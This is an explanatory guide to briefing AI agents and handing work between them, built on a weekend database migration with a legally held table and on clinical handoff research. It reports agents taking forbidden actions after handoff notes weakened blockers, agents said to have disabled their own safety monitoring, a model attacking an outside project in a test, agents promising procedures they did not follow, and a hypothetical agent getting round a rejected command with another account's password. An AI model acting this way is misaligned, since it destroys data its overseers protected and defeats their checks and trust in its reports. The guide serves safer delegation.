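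Doctors can also leave out a condition when they hand over a patient. Suppose a day doctor wants a patient to have no blood thinner until the surgeons decide whether to operate. "No blood thinner tonight unless the surgeons clear it" keeps that condition. If the day doctor instead puts "Surgeons to decide about the blood thinner", the night doctor may assume that the surgeons are dealing with it and let the nurse give the nine o'clock dose still on the chart.

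Sun and colleagues set up the conditions that produced these notes, so the percentages don't show how often agents write them on their own. A smaller comparison, with 48 runs per version, is a little closer to everyday use. A light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers and led to no forbidden actions. Their "normal handoff", with two rounds of summarizing, weakened all the blockers and led to forbidden actions in 54.2 percent of runs.

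The executor's instructions also contributed to the result. The executor was told to treat the note as authoritative, take the permitted alternative if the note contained an explicit blocker, and proceed if it contained only a caveat. An agent without that last instruction might be more cautious. But an ordinary helper agent is in a similar position to the executor's, because it has little information beyond its delegation message.

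Models differed widely. Across all kinds of note, including the intact ones, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did so in 58 percent of runs with reasoning on and 43 percent with it off. More reasoning didn't protect that model from a bad note. A company can't assume that its agent will behave like the average of the six configurations in the experiment, some of which newer models have since replaced.

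### Which field stops the forbidden action

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 notes, nearly all of which had weakened blockers, and ran each note through two executor setups. Given the unrepaired notes, the executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent of runs and recognised the blocker in 6.2 percent.

The researchers next added four fields to each note: the stop status, the unmet condition (the "prerequisite"), the person or department responsible for resolving it, and a permitted fallback. Forbidden actions fell to zero and recognition rose to 99.2 percent.

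To find which field mattered most, researchers left out one field at a time. In a separate test with newly written notes, they added only one. Without any repair, executors in that test chose forbidden actions in 81.2 percent of runs.

| Field | What it contains | Forbidden actions with only this field added | Forbidden actions with only this field left out |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Stop status | That the action must not go ahead | 0% | 7.0% |
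| Unmet condition | What has to happen first | 73.4% | 0% |
| Responsible person | Who can resolve it | 21.9% | 0% |
| Permitted fallback | What to do in the meantime | 10.9% | 0% |

The stop status was the only field that prevented every forbidden action by itself, and the only one whose omission allowed any. Stating only the unmet condition had almost no effect. An executor that read "security approval is missing" still asked to send the summary about three times out of four. This may surprise people who write briefings, because to them the missing approval obviously means "don't send it".

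The stop status got a perfect score partly because the executor's instructions already told it to obey explicit blockers. An agent without that rule may give less weight to the same words. The fallback may have done well because the researchers replaced the note's recommended action when they added it, so an executor that simply followed the recommendation would have chosen correctly.

The migration agent needs more than the stop status. The table alone suggests that the status would be enough, but each run ended after one action, while the agent works all weekend. It needs the fallback to know how to continue without the complaints table. It needs the other two fields in case it gets a message on Sunday claiming that the hold is over, because they determine who could truthfully make that claim and in what form.

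The experiment also did not test whether executors would proceed once a blocker was lifted, so an agent that refused every request would have scored perfectly. Sun and colleagues suggest adding cases in which someone has given the approval, so that a good agent has to go ahead in some tasks and hold back in others.

Another remedy was to change the executor's instructions and leave the notes as they were. When the executor had to check for visible authorization before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent. Strictly requiring authorization reduced them to zero, as did telling the executor to request human approval. Such a rule would suit a standing context file because it applies to many tasks. But it doesn't fix the note, so another agent that received the same note without the rule would be just as likely to take a forbidden action.

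For the migration, the rule would have to require specific permission to delete each table. Otherwise the agent could treat the engineer's general order to delete the originals as permission to delete all forty.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that all of these tasks, permissions and actions were synthetic. The executor chose from a short list and could not search for the policy or find out whether someone had approved the request since the review. A real agent could do both, which might keep a bad note from misleading it. But it might also find an old approval for a similar case and treat it as current.

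### The legal hold, written badly and well

The engineer might mention the hold like this:

"Please migrate all forty tables by Monday and delete the originals. Legal still has to sign off on complaints, so someone should check with them before the final clean-up."

A colleague who knew about the lawsuit would understand the order, but as written it covers all forty tables, including the one that nobody may delete. "Someone" might be the agent, the engineer or a helper. "Check with them" describes an activity rather than a condition to be met, so an agent could email the legal department on Saturday, get no answer, and conclude that it had checked.

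With the four fields, the briefing could contain these lines:

- **Stop:** Don't move, change or delete the complaints table.
- **Until:** The legal department clears this table in writing.
- **Who can lift the hold:** Only the legal department, which is closed until Monday. I can't lift it, and neither can another agent.
- **Meanwhile:** Migrate the other 39 tables, leave the old server on, and report the complaints table as not migrated.

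The next sentence or two can give the reason for the hold and the warning that a perfect copy isn't good enough. A contingency plan can cover related records: "If you find complaint records in any other table, treat that table the same way and tell me on Monday." The agent that finds the scanned letters then doesn't have to work out from the purpose of the hold that they may be evidence.

The fallback has to be something the agent can do without anyone's help. "Ask legal" is a poor fallback on a Saturday, because the agent would be stuck waiting for a reply as its deadline approaches. A better one is to migrate the other 39 tables, which is useful work the agent can do without an answer.

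The four lines also have to reach every helper, so the engineer can tell the agent to copy them word for word into each delegation message about the old database. Exact copying matters because paraphrasing weakened the blockers in the experiment, and compaction can do the same within one session by shortening or dropping a limit.

As another safeguard, the engineer can list the tables the agent may delete, as well as naming the one it may not. If the agent gives a helper its share of the list but forgets to mention the hold, the helper still has no permission to delete the complaints table. The engineer should write the list, since an agent compiling it from the database might include all forty tables.

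It makes sense to reserve the full four-line form for actions that nobody can undo, and to state other limits in a sentence. If every preference about file names took four lines, the legal hold would be hard to find among trivial rules.

### Permissions behind the wording

Even careful wording doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect a limit. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI found two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a situation in which a model had attacked an outside software project during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. In the replays, evidence that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, and even an explicit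 ban failed in a few runs.

Neither case shows how often an agent would ignore a legal hold in ordinary office work. But the company can't restore evidence once it is gone, so an agent that usually obeys is not enough protection.

The engineer's simplest precaution is to change the agent's credentials so that it can't alter or delete the complaints table. The database will then reject any such command, even if the agent has misunderstood the hold or a helper was never told about it. The agent must not be able to restore its own access, or it could get around the restriction. The UK institute, AISI (2026), applies the same principle to its own tests. It says an evaluation environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

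The briefing also has to fill gaps left by technical permissions. When a database rejects a command, the error message usually doesn't include the reason. An agent told to delete forty tables may mistake the rejection for a fault and look for a way around it, such as another account whose password is in a configuration file. If the briefing contains the four lines, the agent has an explanation for the rejection and knows what to do instead.

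Permissions are also too coarse to enforce many limits. The agent needs the right to delete the other 39 originals, and the database can't easily check that a table's copy is complete before deleting the original. It also can't detect that one of those tables contains letters that may be evidence. For these limits, the company depends on the briefing and the agent's judgment.

A briefing therefore complements technical permissions but cannot replace them. When safety depends too much on the briefing's wording, the engineer can often change the job instead. The sales staff need the new database at 8 a.m. on Monday, but the old one doesn't have to be empty by then. The agent could copy and compare tables all weekend without permission to delete anything, and the engineer could approve the deletions on Monday after reading its report. That would protect the scanned letters as well as the complaints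 table, and the company would only have to run the old server a little longer.

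## Read-back and questions before the work starts

Even with clear wording and well-chosen permissions, the sender can't be sure what the receiver has understood. Senders are poor judges of this, as Chang and colleagues found with interns. Clinicians guard against misunderstandings by having the receiver respond before the sender leaves. The agent in the weekend migration can likewise reply on Friday evening, before it changes the database.

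### Three checks for different errors

A receiver can repeat the sender's words, restate the plan in new words, or ask questions. In the examples below, a laboratory phones a night doctor about a patient's low potassium, and the doctor then discusses it with the day doctor.

| Check | Example | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Repeating the words | "Potassium two point nine." | The receiver misheard, or the sender misspoke | The receiver heard correctly but misunderstood |
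| Restating the plan | "So I replace it now and test again at four." | The receiver drew the wrong conclusion | A mistake that both of them share |
| Asking a question | "Is she still on the diuretic?" | The sender left something out | A gap the receiver doesn't notice |

An incident in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory shows the limits of reading an order back. After the hospital pharmacy closed, staff took the antibiotic Zosyn from a night cabinet and gave a patient two doses. The next day the pharmacy pointed out that Zosyn is derived from penicillin, and staff stopped the drug. The patient, who was presumably allergic to penicillin, wasn't harmed. US hospital accreditors want anyone who takes an order by phone to write it down, read it back and get confirmation. But if the nurse heard "Zosyn" correctly, reading it back would only have confirmed the mistake. Restating the order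 as "an antibiotic that's safe with a penicillin allergy" would have given the doctor a chance to notice the error.

An agent can't mishear a typed briefing, so having it repeat the briefing word for word mostly checks the sender's typing. That has some value, since AHRQ warns that typing errors and automatic corrections can change the meaning of a text message. An engineer who typed "29 tables" instead of "39" might notice the mistake when the agent repeats it. Repetition is more useful when the agent delegates work. If each helper begins by quoting the limits it received, the engineer can check the log to see whether the legal hold reached every helper intact.

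The agent is unlikely to ask about a legal hold that the engineer forgot to mention, because the instructions look complete without it. But if the agent restates the expected result, for example by writing "On Monday morning the old server will have no tables left", the engineer may remember the email from the legal department.

### What repetition achieves in hospitals

The most direct evidence comes from laboratories that phone urgent results to the ward. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports a test at three health care organisations of a rule that whoever took such a call had to repeat the message. In 822 calls, the callers found and corrected 29 errors (3.5 percent). Doctors took 95 of the calls and made 6 of the errors. Asking for the repetition and listening to it took an average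 of 12.8 seconds per call. That adds up to just under three hours for all the calls, or about six minutes for each error corrected.

Barenfanger and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure harm to patients. Some recipients might have noticed a wrong number later anyway, and nobody could count the errors that the read-back missed. Still, it is easy to see how the rule worked. When a recipient read back a wrong result, the caller heard it and corrected it immediately.

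Repeating a fact may also help the receiver remember it. Researchers ran 88 simulated emergencies in which nurses and anaesthetic assistants knew details about a patient, and an anaesthetist arrived knowing none of them. They used video to classify the anaesthetist's response each time someone mentioned one of the details. Anaesthetists were 8.27 times more likely to know a detail if they had read it back, and 3.16 times more likely if they had answered in some other way, than if they had said nothing in response.

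The anaesthetists chose what to repeat, so the read-back may not have caused the better memory. A doctor who considers a detail important will probably both repeat and remember it. The read-back is useful to the sender either way, because it is a sign that the doctor was paying attention.

Trauma teams use the full closed loop, in which someone repeats the leader's order and the leader confirms it. *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 89 videos from a children's trauma centre and found 387 spoken orders. Nearly all were audible, but the leader directed only a third at a particular person, and 26 percent had a closed loop. At any given moment, staff were about 3.6 times as likely to complete an outstanding order if the loop had been closed.

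This result is about speed, although El-Shafy and colleagues also write that closed loops prevent errors. It may overstate even the effect on speed, because a nurse with free hands can both answer the leader and start the task at once, while a busy nurse does neither.

*Trauma teams and time to early management during in-situ trauma team training*, by Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues, found that teams decided on surgery sooner when the leader started more of the closed-loop exchanges, but later when other team members did. Those members may have started exchanges because the case was confusing, which would also have delayed the decision. The medical reference StatPearls concludes that there is little empirical evidence for closed-loop communication in health care, unlike in aviation.

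### How rarely receivers check

Receivers seldom use these techniques in ordinary handoffs. In 2010, observers at a Chicago teaching hospital watched 48 handoffs on a ward run by experienced doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without trainees. The receiver read something back in only eight (17 percent) and took notes in eleven. Nodding, eye contact and remarks such as "okay" each occurred in at least half of the handoffs.

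These signs of attention don't confirm that the receiver understood. But the clinicians rated communication somewhat better in handoffs where the researchers saw more nodding and agreement. People who write briefings could likewise mistake an agent's polite, confident reply for evidence that it understood.

Receivers asked an average of 2.1 questions per handoff, and a handoff typically covered eight patients. A third of the questions were about hospital systems, such as whether the laboratory runs a certain test at weekends. Most of the others asked the sender to repeat or clarify something. Questions about the next step, or about something the sender had not covered, are the most likely to uncover an omission, but receivers asked them only about once in every two handoffs.

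Receivers may stay silent partly out of custom. The study *Medical handovers* found that the incoming doctor rarely takes an active part until the sender reaches the tasks and asks for questions at the end. Some doctors consider it patronising to ask a colleague for a read-back. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* surveyed 92 surgical staff. Most agreed that read-backs reduce errors, but nurses rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle.

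None of this has to stop an engineer from asking an agent for a restatement, because the agent writes one in seconds and the engineer doesn't have to worry about seeming patronising. But the agent's restatement reveals less than a clinician's would.

### Why an agent's promise is weak evidence

A doctor who stopped listening partway through a handoff will struggle to summarise it, so a good summary suggests that the doctor paid attention. Producing the summary may also help the doctor remember the handoff. An agent has the whole briefing in its context window and can paraphrase any part of it. The engineer already knew that the agent could process the text, and a fluent paraphrase doesn't show that it will follow the briefing ten hours later.

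Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, examined how far agents' actions differ from their promises about how they will work. The main experiment gave six models a set of fifty files to check, with one tool that read a single file and another that processed many at once. The required procedure was to read each file individually. Shin compared what each model wrote with the log of its tool calls, and defined the compliance gap as

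compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model agrees to the procedure − share in which it follows the procedure

Under the default prompt, none of the six models read the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none. At least 90 percent of replies across the six models expressed agreement.

Shin gives the default prompt only as "check these files", which makes the result harder to interpret. If the models received no more explicit instruction, using the faster tool did not violate the prompt, although a promise to read each file individually would still have been false. When the prompt included "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90 to 100 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B complied 10 percent of the time, and GPT-4o still never did. All six models are old, and newer ones may keep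 their promises more often.

Compliance also varied by procedure. The models recorded a reason for each decision in 97 percent of sessions that required it, but hid personal data before analysing it in only 4 percent. They had no shortcut tool in the personal-data task, so they skipped the step. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards models for how their text reads, because a written reason makes an answer look better, while hiding the data first adds work that the final text may not show. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments never varied what the training rewarded. In a small pilot, Shin trained two smaller models further on examples of compliance. They chose the right tool more often but still never completed the whole procedure.

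Shin also asked nine people to judge, from the text alone, whether agents had followed the procedure. The majority verdict was wrong for all 15 compliant sessions. Guessing among the three possible answers would probably have got a few right, so the raters seem to have been too suspicious and also to have lacked information. Language models that judged the same texts were right 40 to 53 percent of the time on average, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

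A mathematical argument in the paper goes further and states that nobody can detect the gap from text. Let *B* be what the agent did and *Y* what it wrote. Shin considers the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict:

*D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*]

Here E[*B* | *Y*] is the best prediction of the behaviour from the text. If *D* is independent of *Y*, no reader of the text can learn anything about *D*. This is correct but close to circular, since *D* is whatever the text doesn't predict, and its independence from *Y* is assumed. The argument can't show how large *D* is in practice. The language models' modest success suggests that the text contains some clues.

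The log is still much better evidence than the text, and Shin found that a timely correction can work. After one corrective message during the session, the models followed the procedure in all 30 sessions that had used the default prompt. An engineer who reads the log of the first table before going home could therefore notice that the agent isn't doing what it said it would, while the problem is still easy to fix.

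Requiring the models to report their findings on each file before opening the next also helped, with average compliance at 63 percent. The engineer could similarly require the agent to log, after each table, how many values it compared and how many differed. The agent could invent those numbers, but the engineer can check some of them against the database.

### Restatements that can fail

A restatement is more informative if the engineer could find an error in it. The engineer couldn't find one in "I understand that the complaints table is under legal hold and will proceed carefully", because the agent hasn't said what it will do. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, an agent could mention a blocker and still choose the forbidden action.

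The engineer can instead ask the agent what it will do first, what it is assuming, and what would make it stop. The engineer can compare the predicted actions with the log within minutes. The assumptions are useful because they concern things the briefing omits, so the agent can't copy them from it. The stop conditions show whether the agent treats a limit as a reason to stop or just as a remark.

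It helps if the agent looks around the database before it answers, with permission to read but not to change anything. Otherwise it can only rephrase the briefing. In the migration, the engineer has included the four lines about the legal hold, and the agent spends ten minutes reading the list of tables. It then replies:

- **First actions:** Copy the customers table, compare every value, and delete the original rows. Then do the same for orders and invoices.
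- **Assumptions:** Deleting rows from one table doesn't affect any other table. Nobody else will change the old database this weekend.
- **Reasons to stop:** Three failed comparisons in a row, or any step that would require changing the complaints table.

The agent has understood the hold correctly, but its first assumption is wrong, and an ordinary summary would not have revealed the mistake. Every complaint belongs to a customer, and years ago someone set up the old database so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's complaints. The agent would have emptied the complaints table on Friday evening without running any command on it.

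The engineer hadn't thought of this when writing the briefing, but remembers a colleague who once deleted a test customer and lost the attached complaints. Changing the agent's credentials might not have prevented the loss, because some databases carry out a linked deletion even if the user has no permission to delete from the second table.

The engineer replies, "That assumption is wrong. Deleting a customer also deletes the customer's complaints. Copy and compare the customers table, but delete nothing from it. Check for other links like this before you delete anything, and send me the new plan."

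The agent finds no other links to the complaints table. Its new plan is to migrate 38 tables and delete their originals, copy the customers table but keep the original, and leave the complaints table alone. The engineer confirms the plan, which completes the read-back, and adds the correction to the four lines about the hold so that the helpers get it too.

The engineer might easily have missed the problem, because an agent can list only the assumptions it recognises, and the one that matters is hard to spot in a list of thirty. The engineer could ask for the five assumptions that would do the most damage if they were wrong. It also helps to ask about a case that isn't in the briefing, such as "What would you do if you got an email on Sunday saying that the hold was over?" A good answer is that only written clearance from the legal department counts, and that the department is closed on Sunday.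 An agent that would go ahead because of the email has misunderstood who can lift the hold.

Shin tested promises, not restatements of this kind, so writing down specific actions may still make an agent more likely to carry them out. A company could test this on practice tasks by asking for a restatement in only half of the runs. Until then, it is safer to assume that a restatement helps the engineer find mistakes but doesn't make the agent more likely to follow it.

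### How long a question can wait

Agents can also ask questions after they have started work, but by then the answer may be worth less. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this drop in value over more than 6,000 runs of 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models have since replaced them.

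In some runs the agent had the complete task from the start, and in others it never received the missing detail. In the rest, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied the detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the work. The researchers calculated these percentages from the average number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. Agents could not ask questions in these runs, so the results show how much the answer helped, but not whether an agent would have thought to ask.

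The table shows the share of tool-use tasks in MCP-Atlas and of code repairs in SWE-Bench Pro that succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing detail | From the start | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
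| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal helped early in the work but hardly at all later. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models chose the wrong format unless someone specified it. When they were told after 10 percent of the work, they used the right format from the beginning. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard several steps. By 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

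Answers about missing inputs lost their value more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some of these inputs without help. In another task, the user asked for information from "the customer database" without naming the table. The agents listed the tables and examined their columns until they found the right one. An early answer would have saved them the search, but a late one could still prevent a final query to the wrong table.

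The steep drop for goals is based on only 18 combinations of task and model. Fourteen succeeded when the goal arrived after 10 percent of the work, nine after 30 percent and eight after half. On SWE-Bench Pro the decline was much gentler. In code repair, a goal, input or constraint that arrived after 90 percent of the work still gave better results than one that never arrived, which contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. The office tasks from TheAgentCompany showed no clear pattern, since agents rarely solved them even with complete instructions.

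Some agents did better when a detail came in a late message than when it was in the original prompt. Chance could explain this, but Gulati and colleagues suggest that a separate message may also be more noticeable. If so, an engineer who discovers an omission after sending the briefing may want to send the correction as a separate message as well as update the briefing.

To explain why answers lose value, Gulati and colleagues propose an upper limit:

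value of the answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

*C*(*t*) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If that share is 40 percent, the answer can keep at most 60 percent of its original value. *C* rises quickly when the missing detail is a goal, because a goal affects nearly every action, whereas an input affects only the steps that use it.

The formula treats every completed action as permanent and equally important, which doesn't suit the migration. The agent can recopy a table it copied in the wrong format, but nobody can restore the evidence if it deletes the complaints table. Suppose the engineer forgot the hold and the agent, working alphabetically, deletes that table at seven on Friday evening. Less than 2 percent of the weekend has passed, but an answer to any later question about the hold would come too late to save the evidence. If the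 agent copies everything first and leaves all deletions until Monday, an answer on Sunday night would still be in time.

### Getting the questions asked in time

Agents don't reliably ask questions early, or at all. In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each one 100 times on office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it, so the models might have asked even less without that encouragement.

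The models that did ask questions tended to ask them late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. If the migration takes the whole weekend, a question asked halfway through would come at one o'clock on Sunday morning, when nobody will answer.

Models that asked more often didn't succeed more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11 percent of its sessions successfully and GPT-5.2 completed 3 percent, although the simulated user always supplied the missing information. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm it.

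The engineer can ask for questions as part of the restatement instead of relying on the agent to raise them. The briefing could include this instruction: "Look through the database without changing anything. By 6:20, send me your first actions, your riskiest assumptions, and every question whose answer could change the plan. If you have no questions, write 'none'. I'm leaving at 6:45 and won't see any messages until Monday." Some delegation tools can pause for approval of a plan, which makes it harder for the agent to start before the engineer replies.

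If the agent looks first, it shouldn't need to ask the engineer questions that the database can answer, such as how many tables there are. The departure time matters because an agent that expects an answer on Saturday may put off a question it could have asked on Friday. For questions that come up later, the agent needs a fallback like the one for the legal hold. It can write the question down, leave the affected table unchanged, and continue with the others.

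## Handing over half-finished work

At noon on Saturday, the agent in the weekend migration has copied twenty tables and deleted nineteen of the originals, keeping the customers table as instructed. Then three tables in a row fail the comparison. As its briefing requires, the agent stops and calls the engineer on duty, who decides to give the rest of the job to a more capable model.

Handing over half-finished work resembles a hospital shift change more closely than any other way agents pass on work. The second agent has to find out what the first one did, which of its results are reliable, and what is left to do. The same thing happens when a session crashes, or when a company uses an expensive model for the hard part of a job and a cheap one for the rest.

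### What the second agent has to rediscover

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much effort a second agent spends finding out what the first one already knew. Their 75 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of faults in real software projects, and each would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours to repair. An agent using the model Qwen started each repair. The researchers saved its files after its first change to the program, after the first test that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Many runs never reached the third of these points, so the researchers ended up with 181 handoff points.

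At each point a second agent continued from the same files. It always received the original task, along with one of four kinds of information about the earlier work:

- nothing beyond the files themselves
- the full record of the first agent's messages, commands and results
- a free summary in ordinary prose
- a structured note with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the latest test result, remaining doubts and a recommended next step

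Three models served as the second agent, for a total of 2,172 runs. In the table, a step is one action by the agent or one result it got back.

| Received | Qwen: median steps | Solved | Gemma: median steps | Solved | Devstral: median steps | Solved |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% | 49 | 42.5% | 175 | 34.3% |
| Full record | 41 | 52.5% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 | 49.2% |
| Free summary | 53 | 51.4% | 33 | 44.2% | 123 | 43.6% |
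| Structured note | 55 | 50.8% | 39 | 43.6% | 125 | 44.8% |

Any record of the earlier work reduced the median number of steps by 20 to 59 percent. Without one, the second agent had to inspect the changed files, repeat tests and guess why the first agent had made each change. The second agent also solved more tasks with a record, but the gain was smaller and less consistent. It was statistically significant for all three models with the full record, but only for Devstral with a summary or a structured note.

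Much of Devstral's improvement came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already repaired the fault when the researchers stopped it, so the second agent only had to avoid breaking the repair. Devstral kept 60 of these repairs intact when given a free summary, compared with 47 when given only the files. The 13 additional repairs it preserved account for most of the 17 additional tasks it solved with a summary.

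Unfinished repairs were much harder. In 110 cases the fault was still there, and the second agents, given only the files, repaired 14 to 24 percent of these. The best format for each model raised this to only 24 to 28 percent.

A record was especially useful when the handoff came after a failed test. At those 31 handoff points, Devstral solved 19 percent of the tasks with only the files and 39 percent with either the full record or a summary. An agent can see from the files that somebody changed a line, but not that a test had failed or that the change was a response to the failure.

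The second agent's first prompt was almost nine times as long with the full record as with a note. The agent still processed only about half as much text overall with the full record as with the files alone, because it took fewer steps. Qwen processed even less text with notes, but KC and Budathoki did not count the processing needed to write them.

No format was best for every task. In one repair, only the agent with the full record succeeded. In another, only the agent with the structured note succeeded, and that note listed the fault, the relevant test and the first agent's doubts about the partial repair. In a third, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the agent failed with that note but succeeded with a free-form summary. Each result is from a single run, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

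### A structured note or the latest messages

Software can also hand over only the most recent part of the conversation, which saves writing a note. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a structured note of the same length, using six models as receivers.

In 300 tasks, the receiver had to find the code relevant to a software fault. The score, from 0 to 1, combines how much of the relevant code the receiver found with how much of its answer was relevant. The structured note raised the scores of all six models by 0.11 to 0.16, to between 0.19 and 0.26, probably mainly because the note kept 93 percent of the relevant file names the first agent had come across, while the latest messages contained only 13 percent.

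In another 739 invented tasks, the receiver continued a conversation, a series of tool calls or a progress report on coding work. Each task had 8 to 17 requirements, such as respecting a choice the user had already made. Five of the six models met more requirements on average with the structured note than with the latest messages. Kimi K2, the exception, improved on conversations but did worse on tool calls.

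The full history gave better results than the structured note for all six models. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 43 percent of tasks with a prose summary, 45 percent with the latest messages, 52 percent with the structured note and 58 percent with the full history. When the researchers told it the correct state of the task, it met every requirement in 85 percent. Apparently, it is difficult to work out from a long record what is true now.

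The structured note's advantage also depends on the scoring. When Li, Maeda and colleagues added a requirement that one field of the report match an order's status, five of the six models met all the requirements less often with the note than with the latest messages. Chance could explain four of the five reversals, but they are still a reason not to treat the note as clearly better for this kind of work.

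A receiver may also repeat an operation after reading that it is finished. In one task, the first agent had already updated a delivery address and only the final report remained. Qwen 3.5 Plus received a note saying so, but it updated the address again and never sent the report. The researchers found such repetition in only two of the 114 runs they checked for it.

Errors seem to be more common when a project has many steps and the user refers to them out of order. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with invented procurement projects. Without step-by-step reasoning, a large Qwen model handled 38 percent of projects without an error when it had only the conversation, and 55 percent when it also saw an accurate checklist. In one case it acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. When software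 told the model what to do at each turn and refused any action that didn't fit the state of the project, it handled 98 percent without an error. These differences were smaller when the model could reason at every turn.

Repeating a step in the migration could destroy data. Nineteen of the original tables are now empty, so an agent that copied one of them again might overwrite a complete copy with an empty table. The note should mark those tables as finished, but it is safer for the engineer on call to remove the agent's permission to change the finished copies.

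### When a stronger model takes over

The engineer on call is bringing in a more capable model because the first agent is stuck. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of rescue in *The Handoff Tax*, along with handoffs from a stronger model to a weaker one, using all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger and more expensive Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. One model began each repair and the other took over at one of seven points, the latest of which was the median length of the first model's usual run.

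The researchers measured how much of the difference between the two models each handoff recovered:

share recovered = (success after handoff − success of weaker model alone) ÷ (success of stronger model alone − success of weaker model alone)

Haiku alone solved 60.7 percent of the tasks and Opus alone solved 79.2 percent. When Opus continued from Haiku's full record, it solved 69.2 percent, recovering 8.5 of the 18.5 percentage points between them. Ganz and colleagues report this share as 47 percent because they calculate it at each of the seven points and average the results.

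| Received along with the files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the incoming model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger model did best with no record of the weaker model's work, but the weaker model did worst without a record. Without one, the weaker model took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps to finish as it did with a summary from the outgoing model.

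Sol, the stronger model, recovered 84 percent of the gap with neither the full record nor a summary. With a short summary it recovered only 40 percent, hardly more than with the full record. This suggests that the harm came from what Luna had written rather than from a long record cluttering Sol's context. For Opus, a summary by Haiku worked about as well as no record, so length may have mattered more.

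Ganz and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may become anchored, meaning that it starts from the weaker model's mistaken approach and doesn't move far enough away from it. Consistent with this, both stronger models recovered less when they inherited a longer full record. But in those cases the weaker model had also made more changes to the files, which could also have reduced recovery.

Those changes apparently hindered the stronger model too. For Claude, having the stronger model discard both the edits and the record and start again solved 79.2 percent of tasks at $0.90 per task, including the cost of the abandoned work. Continuing from the full record solved 69.2 percent at $1.61, and continuing from the files alone solved 72.4 percent at $0.81. Starting again is therefore often the better choice for a stuck software repair. The engineer on call can't do that, because the first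 agent has already deleted most of the originals.

KC and Budathoki's agents solved the most tasks with the full record, which seems to contradict these results. But their models were all of similar size, so the second agent was not taking over from a much weaker one. They also described the record in the prompt as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth". Ganz and colleagues put the weaker model's messages into the conversation without any notice that the model had changed, as if the stronger model had written them. When they added a notice, Opus's success rate rose only from 69.3 to 70.5 percent. But the notice did not include an instruction to check the earlier work, which might have helped more.

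It may be better to put the record in a log file that the receiver can search when needed. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small Qwen model and three stronger models on two collections of programming and computing tasks. In 12 comparisons where a stronger model took over, it did better with the log file ten times, worse once and equally well once. Using the file usually cost less too.

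### When a weaker model finishes the job

Li, Jiang and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when the small model took over. It did better with the full record in its context in eight of 12 comparisons and better with the log file in three. Those three all followed work by GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't reveal its complete reasoning. The researchers suspect this made Sol's record less useful. If so, a weaker model taking over may benefit from seeing the stronger model's reasoning as well as its results.

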